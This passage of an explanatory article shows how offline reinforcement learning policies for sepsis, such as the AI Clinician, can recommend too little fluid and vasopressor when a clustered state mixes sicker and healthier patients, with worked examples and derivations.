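# Why pooling sicker and healthier patients makes reinforcement learning recommend too little treatment

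## How does reinforcement learning turn hospital records into treatment advice?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. A programmer assigns a numerical reward to good outcomes and a penalty to bad ones, and the algorithm searches for the rule for choosing actions that brings the most reward in the long run. The algorithm can learn a game by trial and error, but medical researchers can't let it experiment with doses on critically ill patients, so they use *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from past records.

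Sepsis has been a major test case for reinforcement learning in medicine. Doctors disagree about how to dose two of its basic treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, and hospital databases hold detailed records of what thousands of patients received. Many sepsis systems begin by sorting those patients into a fixed number of groups. When a group includes both sicker and healthier patients, the learned rule can recommend too little treatment for all of them.

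### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021, up from 14.1 million deaths in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. Intensive care doctors grade the organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which is higher for sicker patients.

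Inflammation in sepsis makes blood vessels relax and leak, and it can weaken the heart. Blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen. *Fluids in sepsis* (McMullan and Silversides, 2026) gives the working definition of septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Despite adequate fluids, the patient needs vasopressors to keep mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) at 65 mm Hg or above, and has a blood lactate level above 2 mmol per litre. Lactate tends to build up when tissues are short of oxygen. About 40% of patients with septic shock die.

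Doctors treat the infection with antimicrobials and give fluids and vasopressors to restore blood flow. Extra fluid in the veins pushes more blood back to the heart, which then pumps more with each beat. McMullan and Silversides note that this gain tends to fade within an hour. Only about half of patients respond to fluid at all, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026). Vasopressors such as norepinephrine raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels.

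Too little fluid or vasopressor leaves the organs short of blood. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* reviews studies that link severe and prolonged drops in blood pressure below 65 mm Hg to death. Excess fluid seeps into the tissues, and the swelling lengthens the path that oxygen must travel to reach cells and squeezes the smallest vessels. In FEAST, a randomised trial of more than 3,000 severely ill children with fever and poor circulation, about 10.5% of those who received rapid infusions of fluid died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. A later randomised trial in adults with septic shock compared usual care with an aggressive protocol, under which patients received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid in six hours instead of 2. Mortality was 48.1% under the protocol and 33% under usual care, but the protocol also covered vasopressors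 and transfusions, so the fluid may not account for the whole difference. The main risks of too much vasopressor are disturbed heart rhythm and loss of blood supply to the limbs.

Guidelines specify only part of the dosing. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international panel writes widely used recommendations, suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2 litres for a 70-kilogram adult, and rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It recommends norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and an initial pressure target of 65 mm Hg. If patients still show poor blood flow after the first fluids, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive strategy. Clinicians therefore have many decisions left to make, hour after hour, and their practice varies a good deal.

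### States, actions and values

Researchers model such a series of decisions as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step the patient is in some *state*, a summary of the patient's condition that the algorithm can use. The doctor or the algorithm takes an *action*, here a dose of fluid and vasopressor. The patient then makes a *transition* to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The transition may bring a *reward*, which is a positive or negative number. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state.

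A dose that improves the blood pressure now may cost the patient a kidney next week, so the algorithm has to judge each dose by everything that follows it. It does this through the *action value*, or Q-value: the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, sets out the general theory. For a policy that names one action per state, the action value obeys this equation, a form of the *Bellman equation*:

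$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))\bigr]$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the patient moves to state $s'$, and $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving there. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. The value of a dose is the average, over the states the patient might enter next, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of following the policy from there.

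Suppose survival earns 100 points and death costs 100. A certain dose in a certain state leads to survival in 30% of cases and death in 10%. In the other 60% the patient moves to an intermediate state from which the policy's next dose has a value of 50. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value of the dose is

$$0.3\times100+0.1\times(-100)+0.6\times0.99\times50=49.7.$$

If we ignore the discount, a value of $Q$ corresponds to a mortality of $(100-Q)/200$, so a quarter of patients die after a dose with a value of 50.

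Because the equation links each state's value to the values of the states that follow, an error in one value spreads to earlier ones. If the 50 in the example should have been 20, the value of the dose one step earlier is about 18 points too high, even though nothing about that earlier step was wrong.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, which set the pattern for later work on sepsis. The team built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They trained candidate models on 80% of the admissions and used the rest to choose among them. They then tested the chosen model on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals.

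For each patient, the researchers took up to 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divided it into 4-hour windows. Each window had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. When a patient had several measurements in one window, the researchers averaged or summed them. Four hours is a long time in septic shock, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues conceded in a 2019 reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the step was coarse. They defended it as a compromise between the data available and the speed at which patients change.

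Komorowski's team excluded patients who had received vasopressors, had them stopped by the end of the data period, and died within 24 hours of that point. When doctors judge further treatment futile, they stop the vasopressors, and the patient dies. An algorithm trained on such cases would learn from decisions no longer meant to keep the patient alive.

A clustering method then sorted the remaining 4-hour records into 750 groups, which became the states. Two more states, death and discharge, ended a patient's course. To define the actions, the researchers took the total fluid and the highest vasopressor rate in each window. They gave each treatment one level for no dose and split the doses above zero into four levels with equal shares of the records. Combining the five fluid levels with the five vasopressor levels gives 25 possible actions.

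| Level | Fluid in the window (mL) | Highest vasopressor rate (µg/kg/min, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | above 530 | above 0.45 |

The researchers estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If doctors gave a certain dose 40 times in a certain state, and the patient moved to state 312 in 10 of those cases, the probability of that transition was 0.25. The researchers dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limited the system to doses that doctors had given reasonably often.

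Each record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no earlier rewards. Komorowski and colleagues chose survival rather than blood pressure as the goal because treatments that improve short-term readings can worsen long-term survival. They set $\gamma$ at 0.99, so an outcome 18 windows away still counts for about 83% of its full value.

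The last step was *policy iteration*. The computer starts with an arbitrary policy and calculates the value of every dose in every state under that policy. It then switches each state to the dose with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. The result is a table with one recommended dose for each of the 750 states. To advise on a new patient, the system finds the state whose average record is closest to the patient's and looks up the dose.

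In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, far from ready to direct doses at the bedside. They and their critics disagree about whether its method favours giving too little treatment. Researchers have still used the design in later work. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) rebuilt it from the published code with the same 750 clusters and 25 actions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues based a decision aid on it and tried the aid with 24 intensive care clinicians.

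### Why sort patients into groups?

The clustering method, *k-means*, places a chosen number of centre points among the records, assigns every record to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its records. It repeats the last two steps until the groups settle, aiming to keep the squared distances between records and their centres small. Different starting points give different groups. The AI Clinician is the model that had the best results in offline evaluation out of 500, each built from a different clustering.

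Sorting makes the problem small enough to count. If a designer merely split each of 48 variables into "high" and "low", there would be about 280 trillion combinations, nearly all of them empty. With 750 states and 25 actions there are 18,750 state–action pairs. The training set held 13,666 admissions with some 14 windows each, or roughly ten records per pair on average, which is thin but workable. (The real spread is very uneven, since doctors rarely use some of the 25 doses.)

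Discrete states also guarantee that policy iteration ends at the best policy for the table, because a finite table allows only finitely many policies and each round improves the policy or leaves it as good as it was. A doctor can inspect the result, too, by listing the patients in any state, the doses they received and how many died.

The guarantee applies only to the table. As the records accumulate, the average outcome after a dose in a state approaches the true average for the patients who were in that state and received that dose. Those patients may still differ from the others in the state, and k-means does little to prevent this because it doesn't use who lived or died and can't identify which variables matter most. If all 48 variables are on a common scale, the squared distance between two randomly chosen patients is about 96. A difference of two standard deviations in a single laboratory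 value can be clinically alarming, but it adds only 4 to the squared distance.

Some designers have tried to give the important variables more weight. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) reweighted the variables by how strongly they were associated with treatments, clinical states and outcomes, added the doses from the past 12 hours, and then clustered the records into 200 states. Other designers don't group the records. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), a state is a list of 41 numbers, updated hourly, and neural networks replace the table. Such a model can separate any two patients whose numbers differ, but without the simple counting or the guarantee.

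### Confounding by severity, the Markov assumption and overlap

People hospitalized with pneumonia die more often than people who take tablets for it at home, because doctors admit the patients who are already in danger. This is called *confounding by severity*. Severe illness raises both the amount of treatment and the risk of death, so the raw figures make the treatment look harmful, or less helpful than it is.

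In sepsis records, treatment can look harmful because sicker patients often receive more of it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, point out that severely ill patients may receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so a careless analyst would conclude that early fluids are bad. One study in the review by Hiroto and colleagues found that only 17% of patients who needed very high doses of vasopressor survived, but the reviewers warn that such a dose may simply be a sign of extreme shock. McMullan and Silversides give a similar warning about the many observational studies that link fluid overload to death. In both cases it is also plausible that the treatment itself does harm, and the raw association cannot distinguish that harm from the effect of being sicker.

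The usual remedy is to compare similar patients, such as treated and untreated patients with a SOFA score of 10. In reinforcement learning, the state defines which patients count as similar. The algorithm compares doses only within a state, so it treats all the patients in that state as interchangeable.

That is safe only if the state holds everything relevant. Under the *Markov assumption*, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must contain every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. Gottesman and colleagues add that an algorithm learning from doctors' records also needs all the information the doctors used in deciding. The worst omissions are signs that both affected survival and led the doctor to give more norepinephrine. Leaving one out makes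 the estimates wrong, and more records of the same kind will not correct them, whereas leaving out a sign that affected survival but never influenced the dose makes the estimates less precise.

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their data only partly captured a patient's true condition. When critics asked how well the transition table fitted, the team simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the data, and the average course was 14.51 steps and 14.42 steps respectively. This agreement is almost no evidence that the states describe patients well, because a table of counts will reproduce those two averages for any grouping of the patients, even a single state for everybody, as long as the simulated patients start from the same mix of states and receive the doctors' doses.

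The remaining condition is *overlap*, which means that similar patients must have received different treatments so that their outcomes can be compared. If doctors give vasopressors to every patient whose blood pressure drops below 50, the records contain no evidence of how such patients fare without them. The AI Clinician's limit on rare transitions was partly a safeguard against this problem. Even so, in 237 of its 750 states, almost a third, doctors had chosen the recommended dose 5% of the time or less.

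The shortage of matching records becomes severe over a whole course of treatment. If a policy has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with the doctor on each decision, it will match all 14 decisions for about one in 16,000 patients. Real policies agree with doctors more often and less randomly, but Gottesman and colleagues report that, for one sepsis policy, a cohort of 3,855 patients provided only as much usable information as a few dozen would.

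Designers therefore have a reason to prefer fewer, larger states, each with more patients and a wider range of doses. But some of that range may come from grouping sicker and healthier patients together. If doctors gave vasopressors to all the sicker patients in a state and none of the healthier ones, the state would contain many treated and untreated patients, but no similar patients whom doctors treated differently.

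## Why does pooling sicker and healthier patients lower the recommended dose?

In practice, doctors give high doses to most of the sicker patients in a state and to a few of the healthier ones, so the records contain every combination of severity and dose. This makes it possible to compare the doses, but an algorithm that can't tell which patients are sicker will compare a high-dose group of mostly sicker patients with a low-dose group of mostly healthier ones.

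### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A single state holds 1,000 patients, 800 of them mildly ill and 200 severely ill, and nothing in the state distinguishes the two groups. Doctors choose between a low dose and a high dose. Mild patients die at a rate of 5% on either dose. Severe patients die at a rate of 60% on the low dose and 40% on the high dose, so the high dose saves one in five of them. The doctors can see at the bedside who is severely ill, and they give the high dose to 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

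| | Deaths on the low dose | Deaths on the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mild patients | 36 of 720 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Severe patients | 12 of 20 (60%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Everyone in the state | 48 of 740 (6.5%) | 76 of 260 (29.2%) |

The algorithm has only the last row. Mortality is 6.5% after the low dose and 29.2% after the high dose, so it recommends the low dose for everyone in the state. On the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to 100, the action value is about 87 for the low dose and 42 for the high dose.

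If the hospital followed that advice, 40 of the mild patients and 120 of the severe ones would die, a mortality of 16%. Giving everyone the high dose would result in 120 deaths, or 12%, and the doctors' mixed practice results in 124, or 12.4%. An analyst who trusted the table would expect the new rule to cut mortality from 12.4% to 6.5%. Instead, it would cause 36 more deaths per thousand patients than the doctors' practice, all among the severely ill.

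*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, from Johns Hopkins University, described this bias in sepsis policies. *Trajectory Inspection* has a similar thought experiment without numbers. In it, every patient is either "healthy" or "sick", and doctors treat the sick aggressively. An evaluation that ignores severity then wrongly favours never treating anyone.

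Statisticians call the reversal Simpson's paradox, and their standard example comes from real patients with kidney stones. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) uses it to introduce confounding. Open surgery has a higher recovery rate than a small puncture for both small and large stones, but a lower rate when the two groups are combined. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) reports that surgeons operated on 87 of 357 patients with small stones (24%) and 263 of 343 with large stones (77%), which are harder to cure. As a result, three quarters of the surgical patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the puncture patients. When the researchers applied Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, to simulated data based on these patients, it chose the puncture, the worse treatment, because it estimated a success rate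 of about 83% for the puncture and 78% for surgery.

### The derivation

Let $u$ stand for the severity that the state $s$ fails to capture, and let $Q(u,a)$ be the true value of dose $a$ for the patients in that state whose severity is $u$. To estimate the value of a dose, the algorithm averages the outcomes of everyone in the state who received it. Severity $u$ enters that average in proportion to how common it was among those recipients:

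$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid s,a)\,Q(u,a)$$

A policy that names one dose per state would give that dose to everyone in the state. The value of doing so is

$$Q_{\text{all}}(s,a)=\sum_{u}P(u\mid s)\,Q(u,a)$$

The two formulas weight the same values differently. The first describes how patients fared when doctors chose to give them this dose, and the second describes how all the patients in this state would fare if they received it. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the policy needs the second.

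Bayes' rule shows where the weights part company:

$$P(u\mid s,a)=P(u\mid s)\times\frac{P(a\mid s,u)}{P(a\mid s)}$$

The fraction is the rate at which doctors give dose $a$ to patients of severity $u$, divided by the rate at which they give it to all patients in the state. In the worked example, doctors give the high dose to 90% of severe patients and 26% of all patients, so severe patients get 3.5 times the weight they should in the high-dose average (69% instead of 20%). Doctors give the low dose to 10% of severe patients and 74% of all patients, so severe patients get only 0.14 times the weight they should in the low-dose average (2.7% instead of 20%).

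The rest is arithmetic. A 5% mortality corresponds to a value of 90, a 60% mortality to −20 and a 40% mortality to 20.

$$\hat{Q}(s,\text{low})=0.973\times90+0.027\times(-20)\approx87$$

$$\hat{Q}(s,\text{high})=0.308\times90+0.692\times20\approx42$$

With the proper weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the low dose has a value of 68 and the high dose has a value of 76, which reverses their order.

The error disappears in two cases. If doctors ignore $u$ when they choose the dose, the fraction equals 1 and the weights match. If $u$ makes no difference to the outcome of a given dose, the weights don't matter. Neither case applies to severity in sepsis, because doctors consider it when they choose the dose and it affects the outcome.

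Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the same derivation for single-step decisions. In the notation of causal inference, $p(y\mid x,a)$ is the distribution of outcomes among people with features $x$ who happened to get action $a$, and $p(y\mid x,\text{do}(a))$ is the distribution if everyone with features $x$ were given $a$ regardless of their condition. A learned policy that sees only $x$ needs the second distribution, but the records supply the first and, as Liao and colleagues note, generally can't provide the second without further assumptions or data.

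Pooling produces the same weights in problems with many steps. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) shows that when an algorithm merges many detailed situations into a few states, the transition table it learns is a weighted average over the merged situations. The policy that generated the data determines the weights separately for each action.

One of Hutter's examples shows that the reversal can occur even when nobody selects patients for treatment. It has two underlying situations, one poor and one good, and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1/6 in the poor situation and 1 in the good one, and the second earns 0 and 1/2, so the first is better in both. But the first action always leads to the poor situation, while the second leads to either with equal probability. Always taking the first action therefore earns an average of 1/6, and always taking the second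 earns 1/4. An algorithm that merges the two situations and maximizes only immediate reward picks the second action. Hutter notes that similar examples exist however much weight the algorithm gives to future reward. Something similar could happen in intensive care if a drug keeps the frailest patients alive, because the later records of people taking it would then include more frail patients, making the drug look worse.

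The patients in a state don't have to be identical. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) gives a strict condition under which grouping loses nothing, which is that for any action, every member of a group has the same reward and the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. Hutter proved that a weaker condition is enough for the policy learned from the pooled table to be nearly optimal. Every member of a state must have nearly the same action value for each dose, but the members can move to quite different states. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the mild and severe patients' values for the low dose are 110 points apart on a scale that spans 200.

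Hutter's guarantee is also loose over long horizons. If the action values within each state differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy can fall short of the best one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, that is $20{,}000\varepsilon$. Real losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but such a loose bound gives designers little reassurance about states whose action values are only roughly uniform.

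### When does the better dose look worse?

Confounding by severity always shifts the comparison, but it doesn't always reverse it. A simple case shows how much is needed. Suppose that the high dose lowers every patient's risk of death by $t$ percentage points, that severe illness adds $D$ points on either dose, and that a mild patient on the low dose has a risk of $m$. Write $p_L$ and $p_H$ for the share of severe patients among those who received the low dose and the high dose. The recorded mortality is then

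$$\text{low: } m+D\,p_L\qquad\qquad\text{high: } m-t+D\,p_H$$

and the high dose looks worse whenever

$$D\,(p_H-p_L)>t.$$

If severity adds 45 points and treatment removes 5, the high dose looks harmful once the share of severe patients is more than about 11 points larger among those who received it.

Doctors don't need to be very selective for that to happen. Suppose a state contains 800 mild and 200 severe patients, and doctors give the high dose to 30% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones. Severe patients then make up 29% of the high-dose group and 15% of the low-dose group. With that 14-point gap, a treatment that lowers everyone's risk of death by 5 points appears to raise mortality by 1.4 points. If doctors give the high dose to only 40% of the severe patients, the gap is 7 points and the treatment still appears to help, but only by 1.7 points. In a state with few patients,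 random variation could easily hide a benefit that small.

Even an almost uniform state can lead to the wrong recommendation. Suppose only 2% of its patients are severely ill, and doctors again give the high dose to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. Severe patients then make up 16% of the high-dose group and are almost absent from the low-dose group. With $D=45$ and $t=5$, the better dose still looks worse, though it no longer does if only 1% of patients are severely ill. A clustering that labels 98 of 100 patients correctly can therefore still yield the wrong dose if doctors are good at spotting the other two.

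The condition changes somewhat when treatment helps severe patients more than mild ones, as in the worked example. If doctors there gave the high dose to 10% of mild patients, it would begin to look worse once they gave it to about 17% of severe patients. The example's 90% is far above that threshold.

Real systems have more than two dose levels, and the condition applies to each pair. Moving up one level probably adds only a modest benefit, so a modest rise in the share of severe patients can hide it. If severity rises steadily with dose, recorded mortality can rise at every step, and the algorithm will then recommend the lowest level.

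The bias reverses if doctors withhold treatment from the sickest patients. In the formula, $p_H$ is then smaller than $p_L$, and the high dose looks better than it is. If doctors in the worked example gave the high dose to 90% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones, recorded mortality would be 5.9% on the high dose and 43.1% on the low dose. The algorithm would pick the right dose but estimate its benefit at 37 percentage points, when the true figure for the group is 4. Under the same habits, a treatment that slightly harmed everyone could appear to save lives.

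Both patterns can occur in sepsis. Doctors usually raise the vasopressor dose as shock deepens, but they also stop the drug when they judge that a patient is dying. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) found this pattern reflected in a model trained to imitate doctors. Doctors may also limit fluids because a patient's heart or kidneys are failing, and such patients are at higher risk than most. The direction of the bias may therefore differ between the two treatments, and between states in the same table.

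### From one window to two

So far each patient has faced a single decision, but the AI Clinician made one every four hours, and severity usually lasts much longer than that. Suppose the patients in the worked example who survive the first window return to the same state for a second one, with their severity and risks unchanged.

For a severe patient on the low dose in both windows, the chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the true risk of death is 84%. The model has one death rate for the low dose in this state, 6.5%, and applies it twice. It predicts a risk of 1 − 0.935², or 12.6%. (If the second window's records under the doctors' practice also enter the count, the prediction becomes 12.0%, because more of the severe patients have died by then.)

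| Dose in both windows | Model's prediction | True mortality, everyone | True mortality, severe patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.6% | 24.6% | 84% |
| High | 49.9% | 20.6% | 64% |

After one window, the model's estimates favour the low dose by 23 points. After two, they favour it by 37, although the high dose is actually still 4 points better. The gap grows because severe and mild survivors return to the same state, and the Bellman equation gives that state a single value. Each round of the calculation therefore treats a severe survivor as a new random draw from the pool of patients who got the dose being evaluated.

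For the same reason, the model can't represent a treatment turning a severely ill patient into a mildly ill one, which is one of the most important effects a treatment can have. If a high dose did this, the table would record a transition from the state back to itself, as if the patient's condition hadn't changed. The patient would then do well on a low dose in the next window, and the model would attribute the good outcome to the low dose.

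The error also spreads to earlier states. If the low dose is the last decision, the model values the pooled state at 87, but the true value of giving everyone the low dose is 68. Any earlier dose that leads to the pooled state therefore looks better than it is. This favours whichever earlier dose leads there more often, which may be the low or the high one, so the rule that pooling lowers the recommended dose holds most firmly for the decision made in the pooled state itself.

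Some statistical methods for hidden confounders avoid this complication by assumption. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) assumes that the confounding is "memoryless", meaning that once the current recorded state is known, the hidden factors in this window are unrelated to those in earlier windows. This assumption fits septic shock poorly, though it might suit a brief distraction that affects one decision. A patient who was gravely ill at noon is probably still gravely ill at four o'clock, and the doses given at noon affect how ill the patient is later.

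*Trajectory Inspection* includes a patient whose case resembles the two-window problem. The researchers used their reconstruction of the AI Clinician to simulate five courses from the patient's starting state, and the simulated patient survived in all five. The real patient had pneumonia behind a large lung tumour and died of respiratory failure. The reconstruction left out a standard index of patients' other illnesses, so the state had no direct measure of the cancer. This is only one case, and the researchers had looked for states where predicted and actual outcomes differed most. They also found that the way the data was prepared biased the model towards discharge, which may partly explain its overly favourable predictions.

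Pooling distorts predictions over several windows even if doctors assign doses at random. The estimated first-window death rate on the low dose would then be correct, at 16%, but applying it twice would predict that 29.4% of patients die over two windows. That is too pessimistic for the group as a whole, whose true rate is 24.6%, and far too optimistic for the severe patients, whose true rate is 84%. The group does better than predicted because many of the most vulnerable patients die in the first window, so the survivors are healthier on average. *The impact of individual-level heterogeneity on estimated infectious disease burden* describes the same kind of error in health economics, where disease models that treat everyone in a state as alike can make cost-effectiveness estimates too optimistic or too pessimistic. In the sepsis example, random assignment would still preserve the ranking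 of the doses, with predicted two-window mortality of 22.6% for the high dose and 29.4% for the low dose.

### Why more records of the same kind don't help

A larger database reduces chance error but not the bias from pooling. In the worked example, with 740 patients on the low dose and 260 on the high dose, the recorded difference is 22.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 29. A hundred times as many records would narrow the interval to about 22 to 23, making the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. The true effect of giving everyone the high dose is a 4-point *reduction*, which lies far outside both intervals.

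Hutter's work contains a general version of this result. Under weak conditions, as records accumulate, the observed frequencies in a pooled table converge to the weighted average described above, with weights that depend on how the actions were chosen. More records don't move them towards the average that a new policy would need. Resampling doesn't expose the problem either. The Johns Hopkins researchers put confidence bounds on their action values by repeatedly redrawing patients from the database. As they acknowledged, this method cannot detect a bias in the database itself, because every redrawn sample contains the same doctors making the same choices.

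A model that reproduces mortality under current practice, as the AI Clinician's did, may still fail to predict mortality under a new policy. While doctors choose doses by severity, the dose indicates how ill the patient is, which improves the model's predictions. The new policy gives everyone the low dose, so the dose no longer indicates severity.

Suau and colleagues show how this happens in a maze. A software agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. With practice it learns to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its position then reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the colour. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, its performance dropped because position no longer matched colour. They call a description like position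 alone sufficient under one policy but not under others. The maze agent made its own misleading data, whereas a sepsis algorithm learns from data produced by doctors' decisions, but both fail because a summary that worked under the old behaviour stops working when the behaviour changes.

If researchers had assigned the doses by coin toss, about 20% of the patients on each dose would have been severely ill, and recorded mortality would have been close to the true figures of 16% and 12%. Records that included severity would also help, even if doctors had chosen every dose.

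### Lost severity, unrecorded severity and mixed groups

The same recommendation of too little treatment can come from three different problems, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the hospital's data show how sick a patient is, but k-means gives an alarming laboratory value too little weight and groups the patient with healthier ones. Treatment can also mask severity. Two patients may have the same blood pressure even though one maintains it unaided and the other needs norepinephrine. If the state leaves out recent doses, the two look identical to the algorithm, although the second is much sicker.

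This problem is the easiest to repair, because an analyst can go back to the records and split the state. In the worked example, splitting the 1,000 patients into mild and severe gives the correct death rates for each dose in each group, and weighting those rates by 80% and 20% restores the true figures of 16% and 12%. Splitting removes the bias but leaves fewer records in each cell, and there is little evidence about the severe patients, who matter most. Only 20 of them received the low dose, and 12 of those died, compared with 72 of the 180 who received the high dose. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

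Splitting patients into finer groups can't reliably help when nobody recorded the severity. An experienced doctor may give more norepinephrine because a patient's skin is mottled or because the patient seems to be deteriorating, and neither sign may be recorded as a number in the database. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) formalizes this situation. The patient's full condition has a recorded part and an unrecorded part, doctors act on both, and the algorithm must learn a policy that uses only the recorded part. Finer clustering of the recorded variables might separate some of the severe patients if the missing sign happens to correlate with something in the database, but this isn't guaranteed.

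The data fit more than one explanation. A second hospital could have 1,000 equally ill patients, with the high dose itself killing 29.2% of those who get it and the low dose killing 6.5%. Its records of doses and deaths would be identical to those in the worked example, but its best rule would be to give everyone the low dose, whereas the best rule in the worked example is to give everyone the high dose. No algorithm can distinguish the two hospitals from those records alone. Analysts have to add something from outside the records, such as an assumption about how strongly the hidden factor could influence doctors, which yields a range of possible effects rather than a single number.

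A hidden factor can also cause larger errors for some patients than for others. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) tested this with a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients have diabetes and the learning algorithm can't see which ones. The pooled transition table closely matched the behaviour of patients without diabetes. Estimates that ignored the hidden factor were inaccurate overall, and the errors were much larger for diabetic patients. Likewise, in the worked example, the recorded 6.5% mortality on the low dose is close to the true rate for mild patients, who make up 80% of the state, but far below the 60% rate for severe patients.

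Even without confounding, one problem would remain. A table with one dose per state must give everyone in that state the same dose, and there may be no single dose that suits all the patients in a mixed group. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this a substantial drawback of running Q-learning on merged states, because the method can assign actions only to whole groups, not to the individual situations within them.

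In the worked example, this restriction doesn't raise mortality, because the high dose is harmless to mild patients and giving it to everyone works as well as choosing for each patient. Suppose instead that the high dose raises the mortality of mild patients from 5% to 8%. Then 14.4% of all patients would die if everyone got the high dose, 16% if everyone got the low dose, and 12% if each patient got the better dose for their severity. The best single dose is still the high one, but it is too much for the mild patients.

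If the high dose instead raised the mortality of mild patients to 11%, 16.8% of all patients would die on it, and the low dose would be the best single choice for the state. The severe patients would then be under-treated, with a 60% risk of death instead of 40% on the high dose. This would happen even if the estimates came from a perfect randomised trial with unlimited patients. Correcting the weights in the first formula would not help, because they would already be right. The severe patients would get the high dose only if the state separated the two kinds of patient, or if a doctor could tell them apart and overruled the table.

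## What did the study that described this bias find?

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* is a 25-page working paper by Johns Hopkins researchers that came out in 2021 and seems never to have appeared in a journal. In the abstract, the researchers say they discovered a bias against aggressive treatment in the learned policies and reduced it with their method, which builds states from the combinations of measurements most closely tied to treatment and death. Their results give some support to the claim that the policies had this bias, but much less to the claim that the method reduced it.

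### The data and the model

Like the designers of the AI Clinician, the researchers used MIMIC-III data divided into 4-hour windows. From the database's 52,501 adult intensive care stays, they kept the 21,189 in which the patient met the criteria for sepsis at some point. These stays supplied 335,703 transitions, or about 16 each. Some windows fall outside the period of sepsis, so each window has a clinical label of no sepsis, sepsis or septic shock.

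The model has 200 states, plus discharge and death, and 30 actions. The actions combine six vasopressor levels (none, and five bands of doses above zero) with five fluid bands, the lowest of which starts at zero. The resulting 6,000 state–action pairs have an average of 56 transitions each, more than five times as many as in the AI Clinician. Transitions involving vasopressors are still scarce, because patients in septic shock received most of the vasopressors but made up only a small part of the data.

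The researchers assigned a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death, then estimated the action values by Q-learning. They used the *bootstrap*, repeating the calculation 100 times, each time on a new sample of patients drawn with replacement from the database. The spread of the 100 estimates for each action value indicates how much that value depends on which patients happened to be in the data.

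### Building states from what predicts treatment and death

The remedy is *canonical correlation analysis*, a statistical method from the 1930s. It starts with two lists of numbers for each window. The first list, $x$, describes the patient: vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors of the past 12 hours. The second, $y$, contains the dose the doctor then gave, whether the patient eventually died, and the clinical label. The method searches for weights $w$ and $v$ that turn each list into a single score, so that the two scores correlate as strongly as possible:

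$$\max_{w,\,v}\ \operatorname{corr}\bigl(w^{\top}x,\ v^{\top}y\bigr)$$

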